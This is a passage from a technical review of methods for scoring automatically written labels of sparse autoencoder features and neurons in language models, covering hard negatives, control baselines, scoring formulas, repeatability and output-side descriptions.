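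Because features activate rarely, a label can also have good balanced accuracy but very low precision. Suppose 100 texts out of 100,000 activate the "cold weather" feature and the scorer makes errors at the same rates as in the first test. It will pick out 90 of those 100 texts, along with nearly 20,000 that don't activate the feature. The label would still score 0.85, even though more than 99% of the texts the scorer picked out don't activate the feature.

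Simulation has the same bias. If the label for EleutherAI's "stop" feature is just "the word 'stop'", a scorer can predict activity on every "stop" and still get a high correlation, because in the strongest examples "stop" follows "don't" or "won't". In the list of contributions for its 2023 work, OpenAI credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the labels were too broad, so researchers have known about the problem from the start.

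A more direct check, which Han and colleagues also used for SAGE, is to have a language model write new texts from the label and test whether they activate the feature. EleutherAI tried this on 300 labels, with ten texts for each, and for a significant share of the labels, none of the texts activated the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Texts written from that label did not activate it, but texts about objects in the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. Both labels probably fit the examples the explainer saw, but they are far too broad.

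Another check is to have a model write texts from the label and test whether they activate the feature. This can pass a label that is too broad. If a feature responds only to "don't stop" but is labeled "the word 'stop'", the model might happen to write only sentences with "don't stop". The check can also pass a label that is too narrow, because every text written from it may activate the feature while other triggers go untested.

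### Testing with hard negatives

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) systematically search for hard negatives, using similarity to find sentences that are close to the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They test the label on these sentences, which they report are more effective at proving labels wrong. They also report that the test exposes biases in existing labeling methods.

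Ma and colleagues also changed the explainer. Its labels consist of separate components, so a feature with several triggers doesn't need one phrase broad enough to cover them all. The explainer refines these labels step by step, branching into alternatives. They found that both changes improved the labels. It makes sense to change the explainer and the test together, because a more precise label scores little better on a test that never penalizes broad ones.

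EleutherAI had tried something similar in 2024, taking its counterexamples from texts that activate features with similar directions. It put the results in an appendix because the method did not properly account for similar features activating on the same text.

Hard negatives make scores difficult to compare. The "cold weather" label scores 0.85 or 0.70 depending on the negatives, and it might score lower still with texts about snow-covered ski resorts in summer brochures. None of these is the label's true score. A score of 0.70 on a hard test may be a better result than 0.85 on an easy one, but readers can't tell without knowing how the researchers chose the texts.

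### Scoring a feature without a label

A label may score low because the feature has no clear meaning, or because the explainer missed the meaning it has. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, separate these cases by leaving out the label. They count a feature as interpretable if people can tell which texts activate it, even if they can't put the pattern into words.

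Their main test is intruder detection. The judge, a person or a language model, sees five short texts. Four activate the feature to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The active tokens are marked in the four texts, and a similar number of random tokens are marked in the intruder. The judge must identify the intruder, and guessing would be right 20% of the time.

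Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 features from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the texts came from the top tenth of the activation range. They scored above 80% on about a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually scored somewhat lower, but its scores put the features in a similar order (rank correlation 0.83). This agreement is closer than any that Paulo and colleagues found between people and a label-based score, but in that earlier work the people and the models did different tasks.

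An earlier version of the study, Paulo and Belrose (2025), compared intruder detection with the label-based tests on 56 features. Human accuracy on intruder detection had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores. Some features that people can recognize from examples therefore have labels that score poorly, and the reverse happens too. When a recognizable feature has a poorly scoring label, the problem is more likely to be in the explainer or the scorer than in the feature.

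The same method can also test whether a feature means the same thing at every strength. In this variant, all five texts activate the feature, but one does so at a different strength from the rest. If the feature were either on or off and had a single meaning, that text could only be found by guessing. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among strong ones up to 51% of the time, well above chance. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be both on-off and limited to a single meaning. A label that fits a feature's strongest activations may therefore not fit its weaker ones, as happened with the "buffer" label.

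Without labels, nobody can search a database of intruder scores for features about deception, or learn from a score what a feature responds to. The test can show that a feature has a recognizable pattern, but not what the pattern is or whether two people would describe it the same way.

Easy negatives are also a problem for intruder detection. The intruder usually comes from an unrelated text, so a feature for "can't" and a feature for all negative contractions would both be easy to recognize. The random marks in the intruder may make the task even easier, because a judge can sometimes see that they have nothing in common without understanding the other four texts.

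*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a test of recall that doesn't need a label. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes similar ones, and a program counts how many of the new texts activate the feature. Features from larger dictionaries activated less reliably on the new texts. A judge could find every intruder for such a feature and still be wrong about when it fires, because the intruder is seldom a text that fits the feature's pattern but doesn't activate the feature.

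## Control tests: what scores well without a good label

A judge can score well without understanding a feature. On SAEBench's test, for example, a judge that always answers no can get 0.71. Instead of comparing a balanced accuracy of 0.84 with the 0.5 that guessing would get, it is more informative to remove something the score should depend on, such as the label or the network's training, and rerun the test. If the score hardly changes, it was not evidence about what was removed.

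### Rules that never read the label

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia. The runs cover 500 randomly chosen features from one layer of GPT-2 small, and all but one used Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. The scorers had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838, compared with 0.979 for the rule "answer yes if the middle token carries a mark", which ignores the label and the words of the text.

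The rule works because of how the pipeline prepares its texts. In each run, 20 texts activate the feature and five do not. The program cuts the activating texts to 17 tokens around the point where the feature fires most strongly, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. It then marks every token with at least 30% of the peak activation, which nearly always includes the ninth. The other five texts have no peak, so the program marks random tokens. But it resets its random number generator to the same starting value for each text, so it picks the same positions every time, and these almost never include the ninth. It also marks more tokens in these texts, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 in the activating texts, so a rule that only counts the marks scores 0.969.

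Chen gives an upper limit for any rule of this kind. Suppose a rule answers yes to a share $q_+$ of the activating texts and a share $q_-$ of the others. Its balanced accuracy is $\tfrac12(1+q_+-q_-)$. If the rule depends only on the marks, the difference $q_+-q_-$ can't be larger than the total variation distance between the two distributions of marks, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of mark patterns. Therefore

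$$\text{balanced accuracy} \;\le\; \tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)\big),$$

where $P_+$ is the distribution of marks on activating texts and $P_-$ the distribution on the others. For the middle-token rule, a score of 0.979 means that $q_+-q_-$ was 0.958 on average. If the two distributions were the same, the distance would be zero and every such rule would score 0.5. A pipeline could achieve this by copying the marks for each non-activating text from a randomly chosen activating one. Chen derived this fix but did not build it.

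Other pipelines have different cues. In 27 newer Neuronpedia runs for Gemma 2 2B, the texts are 127 tokens long and the peak can be anywhere, so the middle-token rule drops to 0.552. Counting marks still scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the scorers. The current version of EleutherAI's pipeline always marks the same position in non-activating texts, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. With this code, 10 of each feature's 50 test examples had also been shown to the explainer. SAEBench gives its judge unmarked texts, so these rules cannot be used there.

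Simulation data can also contain a cue. OpenAI's files for GPT-2 XL list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. On 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions.

A rule that can't tell one token from another can do this well because simulation pools the tokens of all texts. The correlation between real and predicted activations splits into two parts:

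$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B\hat B} .$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between those averages. $B$ and $\hat B$ are the shares of the variation in the real and predicted activations that lie between texts. If a rule predicts the same value for every token in a text, $\hat B=1$, the first term disappears, and the rule's score can be at most $\sqrt{B}$. On OpenAI's data this limit averages 0.288, so a scorer could do better than GPT-4 just by recognizing which texts are relevant.

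These findings describe the test data and don't show that the published scores came from shortcuts. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the files, and Chen chose the first-five rule after looking at the data. Neuronpedia's runs also don't record which tokens carried marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code and inferred which version had produced them. If the marks on non-activating texts were at truly random positions, the middle-token rule would score 0.880 and do better than the scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The rule that counts marks doesn't depend on their positions, so its score of 0.969 is more certain.

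We can test whether the scorers used the middle-token cue by looking at texts where it gives the wrong answer. The first 50 features had only 16 such texts per scorer. The scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating texts without a mark in the middle and rejected all five non-activating texts with one. These results show no sign that the scorers relied on the cue, but 16 texts are too few to settle it. The scorers may still have used the number of marks, since they tended to be more accurate on features where counting marks worked well.

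### Shuffled labels

Another control gives each feature a different feature's label but keeps the features, texts and scorer the same. Any score that remains can't come from the label.

Chen ran this control on texts without the position cue. For each of 49 GPT-2 small features, the test used five 64-token windows of ordinary web text in which the feature fires and five random windows. The first five were cut so that the peak was equally likely to be anywhere in the window. Predicting activity on the middle token now gave a correlation of only 0.003 with the real activations. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when given the correct labels and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. Most of the 0.331 came from telling tokens apart within a text. On the same windows,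 the correlations for Llama 3.1 8B were 0.194 with correct labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

This is good evidence that the labels contain information about when features fire. It also suggests that Neuronpedia's stored texts inflate scores. Jev scored 0.478 on those texts for the same features, although they are also shorter and a larger share of them activate the feature. The middle-token rule scored higher than Jev on these texts, at over 0.7.

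The ranking of features changed less than the scores did. Jev's scores on the two sets of texts had a rank correlation of 0.73, and Chen's prespecified test did not show that the cue reorders features. But with 49 features and one scorer, the test could have missed a partial reordering.

The cue may be a bigger problem for anyone who *trains* a scorer on such texts. Chen trained a small model on the stored texts and labels of 360 features, and its predictions for new features correlated with the real activations at 0.526. The same model trained without labels reached 0.438, so most of what it learned was where peaks tend to be and which kinds of word tend to activate features.

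A label can easily outscore a shuffled one, because the shuffled label usually concerns an unrelated subject. "Weather" would easily pass this test for a feature that fires only on cold weather, even though the label is too broad.

### Random networks

A label can also describe a feature accurately when the feature has nothing to do with what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the whole pipeline on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

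- the trained model;
- a version with random numbers in place of all the weights, matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- a version with the same random weights but the trained token embeddings;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, which is the trained model with a new random vector for each token every time it appears, so that the same word never produces the same input twice.

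Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each SAE. The score was the area under the ROC curve on the fuzzing test, which is the chance that the scorer rates a correctly marked text above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to 0.5. The gap between trained and random was clearer in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

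Many features of the random networks respond to a single word. One feature in the untrained model fires on "papers", and its label describes "papers" in academic and legal contexts. A high score for such a label is reasonable, because even an untrained network gives each token its own fixed vector, so the word can leave a recognizable pattern in later layers. The scores fall when the control removes this consistency.

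Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature depends on particular tokens with the entropy

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v ,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the feature's activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token $v$. The entropy is zero if the feature fires on one token only, and it grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random models it did not. Only the trained models had features with both high entropy and high scores, but an average score hides that difference.

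Explainers also found themes that weren't there. In one fully randomized model, a feature fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". According to its label, it responds to nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

A random network's activations might split so neatly into features for two reasons. First, language may already have a sparse structure that random weights preserve. Suppose an input is a sum of a few directions, $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\mathbf{z}$, which has the same few nonzero coefficients along new directions. Second, random networks may create some of this structure themselves. When Heap and colleagues passed sparse data and Gaussian noise through a small random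 network, SAEs could represent the two outputs almost equally sparsely. They did not settle which explanation matters more for language models.

If the first explanation is right, the SAE is working properly and the features describe the text, but it would be a mistake to credit them to the network's training. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may faithfully describe the simple computation that a random network performs. They claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that an SAE has found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find such features in trained models. Their results come from one family of models. In an earlier comparison using chess, however, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

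### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained network and randomizes parts of the SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this tests a different source of apparent interpretability than randomizing the network does.

The main experiments use Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. One version of the SAE freezes the decoder's directions at their random starting values. A "soft-frozen" version lets them move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. A third version freezes the encoder's vectors and learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

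GPT-4o mini labeled 200 features from each SAE and then judged 100 texts per feature, half of which activated it. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. These scores come from single runs, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to chance. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

A label score depends only on when a feature fires. The encoder determines this, and it trains freely in the soft-frozen version, which makes the near-tie less surprising. The decoder can also learn somewhat, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has 36% of its squared length in other directions. Features scored much worse when their firing patterns were close to random.

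A good label score therefore doesn't show that the network uses a feature's direction. By the paper's calculation, the chance that any of the soft-frozen features could reach a given direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space is below $10^{-315}$. Yet their labels are almost as accurate as those of the trained features. This matters most for claims about steering or about a feature's role in a computation, because those depend on the direction.

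The paper also tests SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from directions that are mostly wrong. However, the artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real ones.

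The paper argues that single directions need to be right because people label and steer features one at a time. An SAE that was right only as a whole would not support these main uses. In the paper's tests of small groups, classifiers that used the five most relevant features for a concept were only 3% to 8% more accurate with trained SAEs than with the best partly random ones.

Trained SAEs do perform better on measures that don't involve labels. In 30 comparisons with partly random versions, they were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at single-feature classification in 21 and at editing facts in 20. The researchers describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design report its scores next to those of the partly random versions.

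### Formulas that miss a broad label

The formula that turns answers into a score can be flawed even when the test data is good and the SAE is well trained. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests formulas by making a fitting label worse in a known way and checking whether the score drops.

They illustrate the problem with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on pets. The table gives the recall, precision and intersection over union (IoU) of four labels. IoU is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

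| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has the same perfect recall as "pet", and "dog" and "cat" have the same perfect precision as "pet". Only IoU is higher for "pet", the right label, than for the other three.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general tests. One removes a random half of the inputs that fit the label, which makes the label too narrow. The other adds random inputs until twice as many fit, which makes it too broad. A scoring formula passes if its score drops noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in each test, for both simulated neurons and real ones in vision and language models.

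Five of the 18 formulas passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (a kind of average of precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Balanced accuracy, which detection and fuzzing often use, failed the test with added inputs because its score dropped for only 54% of real neurons. Pearson correlation detected the change over 99% of the time on a full sample of inputs, but only 60% of the time on a mix of top-activating and random inputs like the one in OpenAI's simulation test.

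This happens because most neurons and features rarely fire, as in the "cold weather" example. If a label fits exactly the 100 texts out of 100,000 that activate a feature, broadening the label to include 100 other texts lowers its balanced accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995, but lowers its F1 score from 1 to 0.67.

Changing the formula doesn't help if the test sample stays the same. With 50 activating texts and 50 random ones, the test has only about a 5% chance of containing even one text that the label wrongly includes, so the F1 score would usually stay at 1 too. Catching the error requires either a very large random sample, which takes a lot of compute, or deliberately chosen hard negatives.

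The artificial tests also seem relevant to real mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced the correct concept with a broader real category instead of adding random inputs. They also tried the formulas on neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer. Pearson correlation scored 0.88 out of 1 at telling correct labels from wrong ones, balanced accuracy scored 0.80, and Pearson correlation on the top-and-random mix scored only 0.66. Passing both tests is necessary, but it doesn't make a formula reliable for every purpose.

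### Scoring the same features again

A useful score for a feature should also stay roughly the same when the test is repeated with different but equally reasonable settings. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) checked this for SAEs on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It separately varied the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer, and the wording of the label (by paraphrasing it). The scorer was always Gemini Flash.

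They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the same feature's score across repeats. A value near 1 means that differences between features are stable, and values below 0.5 count as poor. Estimates can come out slightly negative when there is no agreement. The table gives the result for Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

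| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly changed with the wording of the label, which is reassuring, but they changed a great deal with which examples were drawn, which should not matter. The ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, even though Paulo and colleagues had found that it agreed best with human ratings.

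A change of corpus is harder to interpret, because a feature for program code may really be clearer on GitHub than on Wikipedia. But the scores were also unstable between two general collections of web text, where this explanation is less convincing. A low ICC can also mean that the features are similarly interpretable, so a little noise can reorder them.

Averages over many features were steadier. The mean detection score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four corpora. But the settings together still accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE design did. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. So if two papers report different average scores for two SAE designs, the difference may come from their pipelines. Van der Ben and colleagues tested one layer of each model and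 at most 267 features per condition, and they don't claim that the result holds for all scorers, layers or designs.

They argue for keeping automated scores because tests of what features do don't yet scale to millions of features. They advise repeating the scoring with several random draws before comparing SAEs or choosing features to study. They suggest treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the overlap between top features is less than twice that expected by chance.

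## Labels that name what triggers a feature but not what it does

Nearly all the tests so far measure how well a label predicts when a feature fires. A label can pass them and still give the wrong idea of what the feature does to the model's output.

One feature in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B fires most strongly on words such as "Inauguration", "Election", "Race" and "funeral". The output tokens most closely tied to it are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". The blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* suggests that the feature responds to events and promotes words for their timing, as in "election year" or "inauguration day".

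An explainer that saw only the strongest examples labeled this feature "References to political events and milestones." The label fairly describes the text that makes the feature fire, but it leaves out how the feature changes the model's output. Someone who turned the feature up to get more text about politics would probably get more mentions of weeks and months.

### Swapping a neuron's value

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons correctly describe both what activates a neuron and what the neuron does. They randomly sampled 300 neurons from the about 1,700 with simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the full set.

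Their observational test checks whether a neuron fires on everything its label describes and on nothing else. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for strings that made the neuron fire and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether those strings fit the label. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fit their labels (precision), and the labels covered 50% of the strings that made the neurons fire (recall). A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday and in one about the Declaration of Independence, but not in one about Thursday.

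These error rates are high for labels with such good scores. Weak activations may explain some of the errors, because the test counts anything above zero as firing, while OpenAI wrote its labels from the strongest examples. Among these labels, higher simulation scores did not go with fewer errors (the correlation was −0.1), but the scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

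The intervention test uses tasks that the model always gets right. Given "The year after 2023 is", it answers 2024. The researchers run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. They then run the 2023 prompt again with that activation swapped in. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001. In symbols, the test checks whether

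$$\tau\big(M_{a\leftarrow z}(b)\big)=\tau\big(M(s)\big),$$

where $b$ is the 2023 prompt, $s$ is the 2000 prompt, $z$ is the activation of neuron $a$ on $s$, and $\tau$ reads the answer off the state of the model $M$. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the two sides match.

A single neuron seldom controls an answer, so Huang and colleagues swapped neurons in groups. For concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, they picked the neurons in a layer whose labels best matched the concept and compared them with an equal number of random neurons. The two groups had about the same effect on most tasks, though labels about numbers did somewhat better than chance. Huang and colleagues conclude that using the labels to decide which weights to edit would work about as well as choosing neurons at random.

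Although concepts spread over many neurons, some small groups of neurons did have a large effect, and the labels did not identify them. The researchers picked a third group by how closely each neuron's activation tracked the relevant tokens, and this group had a far larger effect than either of the others. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. Even these groups contained hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way.

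### Writing a label from the output side

SAE features are better candidates than neurons for single-unit effects, and researchers can give an explainer direct evidence of them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to get this evidence.

**Vocabulary projection.** At its last step, a language model multiplies a vector by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, to get one score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. The method does the same with the feature's direction alone:

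$$\mathbf{w}=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d}_i),$$

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. The 50 tokens with the highest scores in $\mathbf{w}$ are those the feature promotes most directly, and the 50 with the lowest are those it suppresses. An explainer reads both lists and writes a label. The calculation takes one matrix multiplication and no text.

The token change method runs 32 short random prompts through the model and records the logits at every position. It then runs them again with the feature forced to a high value and averages the change in each token's logit. The explainer gets the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most. Since the rest of the model runs as usual, it also picks up effects that pass through later layers.

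An explainer can also read these token lists together with the usual activating examples, or a program can join the separate labels end to end.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well each kind of label described a feature's inputs and outputs. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, they steered the model with the feature, and then with each of two random features, while it continued open-ended prompts. GPT-4o mini then picked which of the three sets of continuations matched the label, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table gives pass rates for features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B.

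| Evidence behind the label | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| Token change | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| All three, read together | 66.6% | 64.9% |
| All three labels, joined | 57.7% | 66.9% |

Labels from the strongest examples beat guessing on the output test, so a feature's trigger carries some information about its effect. Combining input and output evidence added 8 to 10 points to the best single method on the output test and up to 10 on the input test. Oddly, output evidence helped predict what activates a feature. This may be partly because the combined descriptions are longer, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect gives Gemini more chances to include at least one activating token. They also call the output test fairly noisy, and even the best labels failed it a third of the time.

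They then compared the input and output labels by hand for 100 features on which both had passed. The labels matched for 41% of the features. For 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, such as elections and years, and for another 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

Output evidence also exists for features that never fire on the available corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that were dead on Neuronpedia and built prompts from their output labels and token lists. Of the dead features, 62% of those from the residual stream fired on at least one prompt, but only 9% of those from MLPs did. Most of the revived features fired on a prompt of two tokens, a start-of-text marker and one token from the lists, and only 12% fired on a sentence written by Gemini. This shows that the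 features can fire, but firing on a lone token at the start of a text is weak evidence about what they respond to in ordinary writing.

Both methods describe a feature's effects in terms of vocabulary, so they may do badly with features such as one that tracks a token's position. Vocabulary projection also works less well in early layers. A short list of next tokens can miss effects that appear much later in the text.

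### Features with no coherent tokens

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights alone to estimate how many features have an output side that a list of tokens can describe. They used vocabulary projection for the output side. For the input side, they compared the feature's encoder vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ with the embedding of every token to find the tokens most likely to switch the feature on.

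A feature counts as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if a few tokens dominate the scores. One such feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". On the output side, an average of 24% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B, with the fewest in the middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early features passed on the output side, but over half did in the last layer. On the input side, pass rates were high in early layers, and almost no features passed after the first third of the model.

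The exact percentages depend on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of a reference layer, but the pattern across layers stayed much the same with other cutoffs. They also switched features off to check that the token lists predict real effects. In the layers they tested, the median change in the logit of a feature's top token was between 0.8 and 7.1, and between 0.02 and 0.13 for comparison features without coherent tokens.

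A feature that promotes no coherent set of tokens may still have a specific effect. In an attention block, the match between a token's query and the keys of earlier tokens determines where that token gets information. Liu and Deng found features whose directions strongly affect these queries or keys in the next layer. Switching off a feature that shapes queries typically changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as switching off a comparison feature that fired at the same place. One label could correctly name the text that triggers such a feature, and another could describe the tokens it promotes, without either including its effect on attention.

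### Labeling both ends

Some features need a description of how their input and output connect. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAFI, an agent that writes three statements for each feature: what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two relate. In the paper's example, a feature fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". The labels "cats" and "affectionate words" each cover only half of it.

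DAFI tests each statement separately, revises whichever one fails and gathers new evidence if it needs to, for up to ten rounds. The input test includes hard negatives. The output score is

$$S_{\text{out}}=\text{coverage}-\text{penalty},$$

where coverage is the share of the total rise in logits that falls on tokens matching the output statement. The penalty counts tokens that match the statement but went down, so a vague statement that fits nearly every token loses points. A language model grades the third statement from 1 to 5.

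On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% on the input side and SAGE scored 78.3%. On the output side, DAFI scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for labels from token change. The comparison favors DAFI because it revises its statements against the same scores. DAFI also used about 758,000 tokens per feature, while token change needed fewer than 5,000.

Both the input and the output statement passed for 215 of the 250 features, but only 29% of those 215 had the same meaning for input and output. Another 64% promoted something different from what they fired on, but related to it. One of these fires on tourism and promotes destinations such as "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". Liu and Deng's spelling measure would probably count against this feature, although the theme is obvious to a reader. The remaining 7% had no supported connection between the two. For example, a feature in the first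 layer fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

The line between "related" and "unconnected" is loose. A language model helped sort the features, and the related group includes one that fires on "alone" and promotes "horrible" and "disgusting". Gur-Arieh and colleagues found matching labels more often, 41% of the time, though they used different categories. By either count, one phrase describes both the trigger and the effect for fewer than half of the features, even among those that are easiest to describe.

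### Whether a well-labeled feature is useful

There is only weak evidence that label scores help people find features with the predictable effects needed for steering models. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.30 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42) between SAEs' label scores and steering scores. The correlation varied with sparsity. It was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token and −0.22 among those with about 520, although with 15 SAEs per group the negative figure could easily be noise.

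The steering scores come from a benchmark called AxBench. A language model gives each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction, and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent answer without the concept scores 0.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the features that steer best. They first measure how concentrated the model's next-token prediction is,

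$$C_k(p)=-\frac1k\sum_{j\in I_k(p)}\log p_j ,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$ and $I_k(p)$ is the set of the $k$ most likely tokens. They amplify one feature, see how far $C_k$ moves in either direction, and prefer the features that move it most. This raised steering scores by 53% on average over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected features, the correlation between label scores and steering fell to about zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer best.

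That may be too strong. The correlation is across whole dictionaries, so it does not show whether well-labeled features steer better than badly labeled ones within the same SAE. The steering test also checks for the concept that the label names, so a feature with a strong and consistent effect can fail if its label names only the trigger. Some of the gap may therefore come from the labels. DAFI's results fit this reading. On 500 pairs of concepts and features from AxBench, selecting features by their DAFI descriptions raised steering performance by 23% over no selection.

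### Why activations can't settle the effect

Observing a model's features and outputs may not be enough to determine what a feature does. Suppose two features fire together at equal strength in every available text. The model's output might depend only on the first feature ($F=x_1$) or only on the second ($F=x_2$). Because $x_1=x_2$ in all the data, both possibilities predict the same outputs. Switching off the first feature would distinguish them, because the output would change only if it depends on that feature.

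Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that recorded activations and outputs can't always determine what an intervention would do. Natural text moves activations only in certain directions. If an intervention moves them in a new direction, its effect could have any size and either sign and still fit the recorded data, unless one makes further assumptions about the model. An explainer that reads activating passages has no more information than those recordings provide.

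Researchers with access to the weights can do better, because they can compute the model's gradient, which gives the sensitivity of the output to a small change in any direction. Guo and colleagues estimate the effect of an intervention as

$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(\mathbf{h})\cdot\nabla F(\mathbf{h})\big],$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $\Delta(\mathbf{h})$ is the change that the intervention makes to it, and $F$ is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. This takes one backward pass through the model per prompt.

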